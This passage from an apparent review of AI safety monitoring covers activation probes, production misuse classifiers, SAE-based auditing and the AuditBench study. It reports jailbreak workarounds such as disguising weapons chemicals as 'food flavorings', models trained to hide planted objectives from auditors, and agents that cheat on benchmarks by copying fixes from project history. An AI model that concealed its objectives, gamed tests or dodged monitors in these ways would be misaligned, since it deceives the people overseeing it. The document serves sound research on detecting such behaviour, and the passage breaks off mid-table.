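The weighted error combines nine kinds of mistake and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe that misses almost every long attack can still have an error of only 6 per cent. An operator who worried more about missed attacks would rank the classifiers differently.

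Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe, but it made training 22 times as expensive because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The ten-token windows came close to the same accuracy when trained only on short examples. AlphaEvolve's design did too, although the search that produced it used some long prompts to score candidates.

The running average that had worked well in Anthropic's study did poorly here, mostly because of false alarms. Poor training of Google's linear probes may be part of the reason. On public classification tasks, Google's linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work had 0.944. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings chosen for larger probes. The table therefore probably exaggerates the advantage of the new designs over linear probes, though not over the attention probe.

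Better probe designs helped little with other changes in the data. The probe with ten-token windows missed 26 per cent of attacks that unfolded over several turns, of which the training set contained only 41 examples. It also missed 42 per cent of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reworded as stories. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design, and that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

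### Pairing the Gemini probe with a language model

In the main results of Kramár and colleagues, prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro both have a lower weighted error than any probe. The best probes appear to come close to these two models and do better than the smaller Flash-Lite. The paper elsewhere describes its probes as more accurate than the language models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but the accuracy claim doesn't match the main results for Flash and Pro.

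The most accurate system combined the probe with Flash. It relied on the probe when the probe's score was very low or very high, and sent the prompts in between to Flash. The best version sent about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, though an appendix puts the figure at about 3 per cent. Its error was lower than that of either the probe or Flash alone. A two-stage system could beat Flash at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

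The project informed the probes that Google now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. The study covers only what users send and leaves monitoring of the model's replies to future work.

### Anthropic's production classifiers

Anthropic's first production system used separate language models to check prompts and replies for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It increased compute use by 23.7 per cent. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful request across functions in a program, or by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". In these conversations the prompt and the reply each look harmless alone, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a classifier that reads them together. It was harder to get past but used 50 per cent more compute than the old system.

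They recovered the cost with a linear probe that reads activations from every layer of Claude while it writes. Training such a probe is awkward because the labels apply to whole conversations. A conversation that turns harmful near the end may begin exactly like a harmless one, and the probe should not learn to flag the beginning. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not raise an alarm, and weighted the loss at each token:

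loss = Σₜ wₜ log(1 + e^(−y·sₜ)), with wₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σᵤ exp(sᵤ)

Here sₜ is the averaged score at token t, and y is +1 for a harmful conversation and −1 for a harmless one. If a harmful conversation has a score of −4 at an early token and 4 at a late one, the late token gets 99.97 per cent of the weight, so the low early score adds almost nothing to the loss. If a harmless conversation has the same scores, the late token again gets nearly all the weight, and the loss is about 4. The formula therefore penalises false alarms heavily but barely penalises a probe for detecting harm late.

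In the production system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of their two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe. Combining the probe with this classifier worked better than combining two language-model classifiers, because the probe and the classifier made fewer of the same mistakes. For a month from December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic to see what it would have refused, which was about 500 out of a million requests.

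| System | Computing, relative to the older two-classifier system | Serious weaknesses found | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

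The saving is large, as the final system adds only about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude. The evidence that it is also the hardest to break is weaker, because it depends on testers finding one vulnerability in this system and two in another. But in about 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is a single strategy that works on most harmful questions.

Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its replies. McKenzie and colleagues are less confident, and cite work in which attackers with access to a model's internals defeated linear probes. Both could be right, because most users of Claude don't have that access. The risk is greater for models whose weights anyone can download.

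In February 2026, Anthropic added probes to detect cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company warned that blocking traffic in real time would hinder some legitimate security research.

### Monitoring agents

An agent may work for hours and call many tools, so a monitor has to find the harmful step in a long record. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Reflection AI trained a probe that updates a small memory at each token, so it can take earlier messages into account. They set its threshold to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless records in a validation set. The probe detected 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text detected 72.7 per cent. When the probe ran on an extra processor, it slowed the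 main model's output by only 0.6 per cent.

This probe takes little compute to run, but preparing it took more than a million labelled passages. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label each passage by working through a series of policy questions. They needed so many passages partly because attack and defence are hard to tell apart in cybersecurity.

Checking a task repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each check of a harmless task has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, ten independent checks have about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of producing at least one. An operator who pays for each interrupted task should therefore measure false alarms per task rather than per check.

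Two of the monitors Gao tested used both activations and text. They had AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, but caught only 64 and 72 per cent of cases at thresholds set for a 5 per cent false alarm rate. A third, designed to detect agents that obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's results, had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 cases in its test. Gao had wanted 40 cases for a reliable test.

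Setting a strict threshold takes many harmless examples, which must be independent and resemble the traffic the monitor will process. Gao's formula requires at least 59 of them for 95 per cent confidence that the false positive rate is at most 5 per cent. For a limit of 0.05 per cent, the share of requests that Anthropic's system would have refused, the formula gives about 6,000.

### What a monitor leaves open in an audit

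An auditor can test this kind of monitor and report how much misuse it stops. That result covers only one safeguard against one type of user, and most of the dangers an audit looks for are outside its scope. Google's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Anthropic's production classifiers cover four kinds of weapon. Neither was trained to detect a model that sabotages code or hides its aims, so a lack of alarms is not evidence that a model is free of these behaviors. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that developers must choose in advance which concepts to monitor, "risking blind spots if risk-relevant concepts are overlooked".

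A correct alarm also doesn't show that the model acts on the property the probe detects. In their truth-probe experiment, Tiwari and colleagues found that removing latents that mattered only to the probe changed its score about five times as much as removing the same number that mattered to both the probe and the model, but changed fewer of the model's answers. An auditor who looked only at the probe's score would have misjudged which latents mattered more to the model's answers.

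Changing the activations gives better evidence than only reading them. Steering with the probe's direction shows whether that direction can influence the model, and removing it tests whether the model depends on it. If the behaviour continues after the removal, the probe may have been reading a by-product, or later layers may have rebuilt what the auditor removed. Both tests need a direction, which the auditor doesn't have for a danger that nobody has labelled.

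## The hidden-objective audit at Anthropic and the case for unsupervised search

The case for searching a model without labels rests on a short argument:

1. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of a property.
2. Nobody can label examples of a property without having it in mind.
3. A model may be dangerous in ways that nobody has in mind.
4. An audit that uses only probes will therefore miss some dangers.

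*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many interpretability groups, also states that probing can identify only the concepts researchers were already looking for. Even Contrast-Consistent Search, a less supervised method that looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get consistent probabilities, needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

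Models have developed dangerous behavior that nobody anticipated. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, and the model began to give malicious replies to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. An auditor who knew about the training would probably have collected examples of insecure code, not of a wish to harm people. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank.

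A probe sometimes responds to a danger outside its training data, but the uneven results of deception probes show that an auditor cannot rely on this.

The argument shows that an audit needs some method that works without labels, but not that the method must be an SAE. An SAE would be necessary only if its dictionary contained the dangerous concept, the auditor noticed that concept among thousands or millions of others, and no cheaper method could find the same thing.

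### The auditing game of 2025

In an auditing game, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and ask other people to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known one, which they describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a second network that scores replies. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that appeared in the documents but not in this later training, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores and not just separate habits.

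Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their techniques included SAEs, prompts designed to expose the objective, and analysis of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

The game shows that auditors can find a planted objective without labelled examples of it. It is weaker evidence for SAEs, because the successful teams could reach the same answer in several ways. The fourth team lacked an SAE, the model's weights and the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of these mattered.

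Google DeepMind's interpretability team praised the game but had a reservation about the training data. A small fraction of the documents given to the auditors were obviously suspicious ones used to plant the objective, so some solutions amounted to "a fancy semantic search", which finds texts by their meaning. If an SAE latent for flaws in reward models is active while the model replies, an auditor can search for training documents that also activate it. But an ordinary search tool might find those documents too, and a real model could acquire a bad objective from its rewards alone, without any document that describes it.

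The team thought it highly unclear whether such solutions would work on a real hidden goal. But it still lists extracting a hidden goal among the things SAEs have proved useful for, and it wants to see SAE research that tries to find evidence of scheming.

Planted behaviours also differ from natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that researchers usually implant them with narrow fine-tuning and that results can vary significantly with the training method. It adds that nobody knows whether tools that work on planted behaviours also work on those that arise naturally. Players in an auditing game also know there is something to find, whereas a real auditor has to decide when to stop searching a model that may have nothing wrong with it.

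### What researchers have discovered with SAEs

Peng and colleagues, who recommend SAEs mainly for finding unknown concepts, support their position with several examples of discovery.

One is the news-headline study described earlier, where the SAE led to more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or prompting a language model, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The same researchers also asked which concepts in speeches to the US Congress predict the speaker's party. The SAE's dictionary included concepts for tax cuts for the wealthy and criticism of Congress for doing nothing.

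Other examples come from language models. Researchers at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active right after the first line, which ended in "grab it", and the second line ended with "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme before starting the line, and the researchers confirmed this by changing the activations. When the model added 36 and 59, one latent represented a sum of roughly 40 and 50 and another represented a final digit of 5, and few people would have thought to train a probe for either.

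Peng and colleagues attribute these results partly to the precision of the latents. If the "rabbit" latent had responded to every animal, it could not have shown that the model had chosen its rhyme.

The example closest to a safety audit concerns the human preference data that developers use to train chat models. Researchers used an SAE to find which features of a reply predicted that people would prefer it. In some of the data, people chose toxic replies unusually often and replies that stressed environmental sustainability unusually rarely. An auditor who finds such patterns can correct the data before developers train a model on it.

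These are good examples of discovery, but none involves searching for a dangerous objective in a finished model. Peng and colleagues list finding undesirable behaviours among future uses. They also acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem, and that SAEs may still prove useful there.

Wang and colleagues came closer to an audit when they used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment. They trained the SAE, which had 2.1 million latents, on GPT-4o's activations for ordinary text. They then ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and ranked the latents by how much their average values rose. When they added the direction of each of the top 1,000 latents to the original model's activations, they found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the direction of one, which they call the "toxic persona" latent,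 made GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activations suppressed their malice.

The search depended on already knowing that the model misbehaved and having prompts that made it do so, so the SAE helped the researchers find the cause of the misbehavior but not the misbehavior itself. They could also get a clue to the cause with less work by reading the written reasoning of reasoning models they had rewarded for bad advice, which sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. But once the researchers had the latent, they could sometimes use it to detect that a training procedure was producing misalignment before their tests of the model's replies did. An auditor could use it as an early warning for other models of the same family.

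### Concepts that the dictionary lacks

An auditor cannot use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a concept that its dictionary lacks. Sharkey and colleagues report that, more often than not, SAEs have no small set of latents for the concept a researcher needs. One possible reason is narrow training data. SAEs trained on ordinary web text generally lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat data had them.

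SAEs can miss much of the information in a model's activations. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Google DeepMind researchers found that larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones leave in the reconstruction error, so at least some of the missing information consists of real concepts.

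A larger dictionary will not help with concepts that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, notes that no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate such concepts without further assumptions. Suppose that, in the SAE's training data, a model recognises a test exactly when it decides to follow the rules. If the two concepts have directions u and v and each has strength 1, the activation contains u + v. Either two latents or a single latent with the direction u + v can reconstruct this sum exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for the single latent. The auditor would see one latent, perhaps described as "follows the rules", and no sign that the good behaviour depends on the model recognising a test.

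People may also remove latents on purpose. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used an SAE that Goodfire released for Llama 3.3 70B. It has 65,536 latents, but they found descriptions for only 61,521. They suggest this is because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". A company may have good reasons not to publish latents that offer a ready-made way to induce harmful behaviour, but a safety auditor would want to see those latents first.

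Defenders can reply that an auditor needs only a clue, not a perfect latent. Wang and colleagues trained their SAE on ordinary text, before the model was fine-tuned on bad advice. It still contained the latent they needed, because the fine-tuning strengthened a concept the model already had. An auditor can also train the SAE further on relevant data, as Google DeepMind did with chat. These are reasons to expect that a search will sometimes succeed, but they don't help an auditor interpret a search that finds nothing. If the SAE lacks the relevant latent, researchers don't get even a wrong hypothesis that they could test and discard.

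### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If an SAE listed the concepts a model really uses, two SAEs trained on the same model should produce much the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights different. They paired each latent in one dictionary with its best match in the other. A pair counted as shared if the encoder and the decoder both gave the same match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

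Only 30 per cent of the roughly 131,000 latents were shared for Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent of about 33,000 for Pythia 160M, a much smaller model. Training nine SAEs on Pythia still left about 35 per cent of the latents in a dictionary without a match in any of the other eight. The unmatched latents were harder to interpret on average, but many had clear meanings, so a single run misses concepts that another would have found. Longer training increased the overlap but larger dictionaries reduced it, so an auditor who enlarges the dictionary to find missing concepts will get one that is harder to reproduce.

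In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that in several models, the latents that matter most to the model were less likely to recur in another run than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents did not recur, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones.

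They traced this to a few extremely large values in the activations, which cause a single direction to account for most of the variance. Many different groups of latents can rebuild that direction equally well, and each training run produces a different group. When Delisle and Tan removed the direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 that recurred rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Gemma 2, the model family in many of the comparisons between SAEs and probes, hardly had the problem. Whole dictionaries remained unstable even with the correction, with only 44–68 per cent of all latents shared.

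Some variation between dictionaries is tolerable in a search. Two different dictionaries can both be useful, and an auditor with the budget for several can read them all, though each one requires another training run. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not as an exhaustive list. The variation is a much bigger problem for an auditor who hopes to read through one dictionary, find nothing dangerous and declare the model safe.

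### Choosing which latents to read

Nobody can carefully read two million latent descriptions, so an auditor needs a rule for choosing among them. That rule can require the auditor to define the target in advance, which an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary. Wang and colleagues, for example, narrowed 1,000 latents to ten by measuring misalignment, which they had already defined.

Comparing two versions of a model is less demanding, because the auditor can rank latents by how much they changed without specifying what change to look for. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports such a comparison for four models fine-tuned with harmful data. Only 7 to 27 per cent of the latents changed at all, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The strengthened latents fell into the same groups in every model, including jailbreaks,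 sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model for further tests, few enough for a person to inspect easily. This approach still needs an earlier version of the model and prompts on which the two versions differ, and a danger present in both versions would not stand out.

If there is no earlier version, the auditor might choose latents that are active when the model does something suspicious. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show why this can go wrong. They gave Gemma 2 9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical test had ranked first for this kind of question barely changed the answer. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403.

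Guo and colleagues recommend calculating how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in the activation, which takes one extra backward pass through the model per prompt. Across four pairs of a model and an SAE, this calculation correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where removal had an effect, compared with only 17 to 35 per cent for a linear probe. A probe that reads only the last token, for example, predicts no change for a latent that is active only on earlier tokens. An auditor who wants to find the cause of a behaviour should therefore rank latents by their estimated effect. But the calculation needs an output to measure the effect on, so it is most useful after the auditor has noticed something odd.

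### Descriptions that mislead

An auditor who chooses latents by searching their descriptions for words such as "deception" can wrongly conclude that a model is honest. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) set up a game in which language models lied to win, and examined Gemma Scope latents on the transcripts. Latents described as "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" stayed inactive in most of the examples. Only one of the expected latents, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

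A latent that responds to text about betrayal may not respond when the model itself is deceiving someone. If the texts that activate the latent most strongly are all stories and news reports, a description based on them will not show whether it also responds to the model's own deception. Sharkey and colleagues add that people who write such descriptions tend to interpret latents as human concepts, even where the model may be using unfamiliar ones.

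The remedy is to start from the model's behaviour and treat each latent's description as a guess. Wang and colleagues did this by selecting latents according to how their activations changed, testing them by steering, and only then interpreting them. Someone who searches the descriptions for "deception" already knows which danger to look for and could train a probe for it instead.

### Probes for a long list of dangers

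An auditor could also list every danger anyone has thought of and train a probe for each. Language models can write many of the labelled examples, so several hundred probes may cost less than one large SAE. Sharkey and colleagues consider automatic dataset construction promising for probes. A long list would cover many of the dangers an audit should check for, and some probes would also respond to dangers similar to the ones they were trained on.

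False alarms add up across probes, as they do across repeated checks of an agent. If each of 500 probes has a 1 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model, the auditor should expect five false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. SAEs have the same problem, and their thousands of latents create even more chances for a false alarm.

A list of suspected behaviours also helps only if its descriptions are close enough to the hidden behaviour, and it is hard to know how close they have to be. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tests a different supervised method with the same weakness. Fine-tuning a small number of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour can bring out a similar behaviour that the model was hiding. Each suspected behaviour needs its own dataset, and the researchers tried very few. They don't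 know how similar the examples must be to the hidden behaviour, or how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

For most audits, running many probes is probably the sensible first step, because it checks for known dangers cheaply. It cannot replace an unsupervised search, since probes only test for dangers that somebody thought to look for.

### Searching without a dictionary

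*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a search tool that uses neither labels nor activations. The paper gives an example of how a capable AI judge can miss a problem that nobody has described to it. A flaw in SWE-bench, a test in which AI agents repair software, let some agents find the correct repair in the project's saved history and copy it. When the researchers showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious, the model called it "a routine investigation step". It recognised the cheating only after reading a report of the flaw.

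Hodoscope compares groups of agents, such as different models on the same test. A language model summarises each action, leaving out details of the particular task. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and calculates how common each region is in one group compared with the others:

Δ(p) = f(p) − average of the other groups' densities at p

Here f(p) is the density of the group's actions at point p. If one model has a density of 0.06 at some point and two others have 0.01 and 0.02, which average 0.015, the difference is 0.06 − 0.015 = 0.045. A person then reads actions from the regions with the largest differences and decides whether those actions are harmful.

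With this tool, Zhong and colleagues found a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code. The project history still contained the original code, and some agents copied it. After the test's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0 to 18.8 per cent, and four other models' scores fell by about 12 points each. The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating.

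| Test | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench (tasks that agents can pass only by cheating) | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

This discovery did not require an SAE, and each investigation took less than ten minutes of human reading. However, the method depends on one group misbehaving more than the others. If every model cheated equally often in the same way, the map would show no difference.

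Language models can also compare the ordinary replies of two models. Jiang and colleagues tested SAEs against this approach by passing replies through Llama 3.3 70B and counting how often each latent was active. The SAE found larger differences than the language models did, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. It was also better at finding unexpected combinations. When the researchers hid ten texts with odd pairings, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones, the SAE picked out the pairings. A language model found them in some runs but missed them when the texts came in a different order. In the training data for Tulu 3, an open model, the SAE helped to find that maths prompts in a particular format led the model to write "I hope it is correct", a habit that nobody had to name before the search.

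The cost comparison counts the tokens that each method processed. It leaves out the cost of training the SAE, which Goodfire had already released.

The SAE lost its advantage in quality when it was compared with a better baseline. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) improved the language-model method and ran both methods on replies to 1,000 real user prompts. They then checked the proposed differences on 500 new prompts. The two methods were about equally accurate and produced equally interesting findings. On a Qwen model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both found the harmful advice, although it appeared in only 3.4 per cent of cases. Only the language-model method detected that the average reply had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE tended to find smaller details. For example, it picked out the characters that make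 up a table, while the language model reported that one version used more tables.

Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that its user was a woman. They correctly found that its replies had become shorter and less detailed, but this was only a side effect of the fine-tuning. The assumption almost never showed in the replies, so no method that reads only replies could have found it. The SAE in this test was run on another model's activations as that model read the text, and had no access to Gemma's own. Kempf and colleagues think a method with that access could plausibly have found the assumption. The strongest reason to search a model's activations, with an SAE or another unsupervised method, is to find dangers like this that leave little trace in its words or actions.

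## AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

People cannot replay an auditing game once they have learned the answer, so it is hard to learn from a single game whether SAEs help to find unnamed dangers. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 report from Anthropic, describes an investigator agent, a language model that audits another model by itself using tools it is given. The agent can audit repeatedly because it can start each audit with no memory of the last. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used such an agent in *AuditBench* to compare auditing tools on 56 models. This is the largest test so far of whether SAEs help in open-ended search, and the SAE tool brought little benefit.

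### Planting and hiding the behaviours

Each of the 56 models is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B that responds as a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaves normally with everyone else, one favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and one expresses scepticism about AI regulation when a specific law comes up.

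Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour, so it learned from descriptions instead of examples.

Many of the models admitted to the planted behaviour when questioned. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and those trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. The researchers therefore collected confessions with an automated questioner and had a language model rewrite them as replies that did not reveal the behaviour. They trained half of the models only on the rewritten replies, using supervised fine-tuning. They trained the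 other half to give replies like the rewritten ones and avoid the original confessions, using Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO). After KTO, confessions fell to 1 or 2 per cent. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives the 56 models.

All 56 models showed their planted behaviour more strongly than the original Llama. The first KTO models also sometimes wrote the user's next message as well as their own. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to an error in 11.2 per cent of the KTO training pairs, corrected it, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The scores below come from the repeated experiments.

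### The investigator agent

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt. The researchers tested it with chat alone and with each of 12 additional tools, running 16 audits per target model in each of these 13 settings, or 896 audits per setting. In each audit, the investigator works until it has written 25,000 tokens, then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model checks whether any of the guesses is correct.

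Wrong guesses carry no penalty and every target has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model, which matters in a real audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test of this at Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate a false positive rate.

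### The scores

Black-box tools need only to send text to a model and read its output. Those in AuditBench mostly get the model to write something other than an ordinary reply, such as the user's side of a conversation, because this may reveal something it hides when replying as an assistant. In the scaffolded versions, another language model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results.

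White-box tools read or change a model's activations. The ones in AuditBench were the SAE, two kinds of steering, the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into predicted words) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations).

| Tool added to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
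| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools helped on one class of models, those trained on documents and then taught by supervised fine-tuning to hide their planted behaviours. Averaged over the five white-box tools, success on this class rose from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. The average includes steering towards honesty, which did 11 points worse than chat alone, so the other four tools gained about 11 points on average. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any class. On the KTO models, the white-box tools lowered success by 3 to 4 points on average.

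The best black-box tools also had uneven results. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits on the two classes trained on documents. Given its overall score of 58.0 per cent, it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its behaviour will readily write more of them, so the tool suited that way of planting behaviours. On the hardest class, where the behaviour was planted with conversations and hidden with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. The scores are therefore weak evidence that black-box search would also work best on a model whose bad behaviour had arisen in some other way.

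### What the SAE tool showed the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues used Goodfire's public SAE, trained for the original Llama 3.3 70B, and its existing latent descriptions. They ran each altered model on 50 general prompts, read the activations at layer 50 and kept the 50 most active latents at every token. A 20-token prompt would give 1,000 entries, and the total across 50 prompts would be far too many for an agent to use. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed latents for grammar and other low-level patterns, then scored how well the remaining latents at each token fitted a common theme. The tool discarded tokens that scored below 0.4.

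The agent received the same list every time it called the tool, and could not run the SAE on a conversation it found suspicious. This seriously limits the tool's use for behaviours that need a trigger. For example, the latents relevant to a model's view of AI legislation may be inactive until someone mentions a law.

The SAE nevertheless had one clear success, on a model with exactly this behaviour. The agent discovered the model's opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 audits with chat alone, and in eight with the SAE. The list included latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias became apparent. Defenders of SAEs say they can be used in this way, to find a subject that the auditor then investigates by other means. But the agent found the bias in 14 of 16 audits with activation oracles, and in 15 with each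 of two scaffolded black-box tools. This model was also one of 12 that the researchers had used to develop their tools, so the SAE's success did not come from a fresh test.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also evaluated the tools without an investigator agent, by giving their output directly to a language model that checked it for evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well in this test did not help the agent find the behaviour. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

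Agents often neglect a useful tool. When text completion was available without scaffolding, the agent did not use it at all in two thirds of the audits. Scaffolding helped because a single call produced many varied samples, which the agent would not have collected on its own.

A tool can also draw an agent's attention away from better leads. Petri's standard tests concentrate on dramatic opportunities for sabotage, and agents that read its reports questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They succeeded in 41 of 64 audits of the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But on a model that withholds information to protect animals, they succeeded in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. Steering models towards honesty instead made them confess to faults they did not have.

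Even good evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the listed test cases. The SAE list for this model included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which identified the subject but not the cheating. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating. A person who knew how programmers cheat on tests might have made the connection.

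The SAE may therefore have done poorly partly because of the investigator. Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffolding may matter less as agents improve. Their comparison also favoured the black-box tools, because the agent could direct the scaffolded versions with a hint but could not control the SAE.

### Other limits of the comparison

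The dictionary came from the original Llama, so a direction that appeared only during the later training would have no latent of its own. The SAE could still be useful, since OpenAI found its "toxic persona" latent with an SAE that also predated the fine-tuning. But OpenAI ranked latents by how much their activity had changed, whereas the AuditBench tool ranked them by how active they were. A latent that is always highly active will appear near the top of the tool's list even if the planted behaviour has no effect on it. Harmful latents also appear to be missing from Goodfire's public dictionary, which could matter for some of the 14 behaviours.

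AuditBench could not include a linear probe for the hidden behaviour, because the auditor has no labelled examples of it, so the result is not evidence that probes are better than SAEs at open-ended search. The honesty steering tool used the difference between activations for honest and dishonest replies, as a simple probe can, but it changed the target's replies and gave the agent no probe score. An auditor could have trained probes for a long list of suspected behaviours and given the agent their scores, but AuditBench did not test this approach.

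A test with a stronger agent suggests that Haiku's weakness is not the whole explanation. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule. Each case lists ten facts, and the rule uses one to four of them. GPT-5.1 worked out a rule from ten cases and the model's decisions on them, and a second language model used that rule to predict the decisions in 90 other cases. Some of the Gemma models had learned to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false explanation and some to give none.

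| Information added to the ten cases | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
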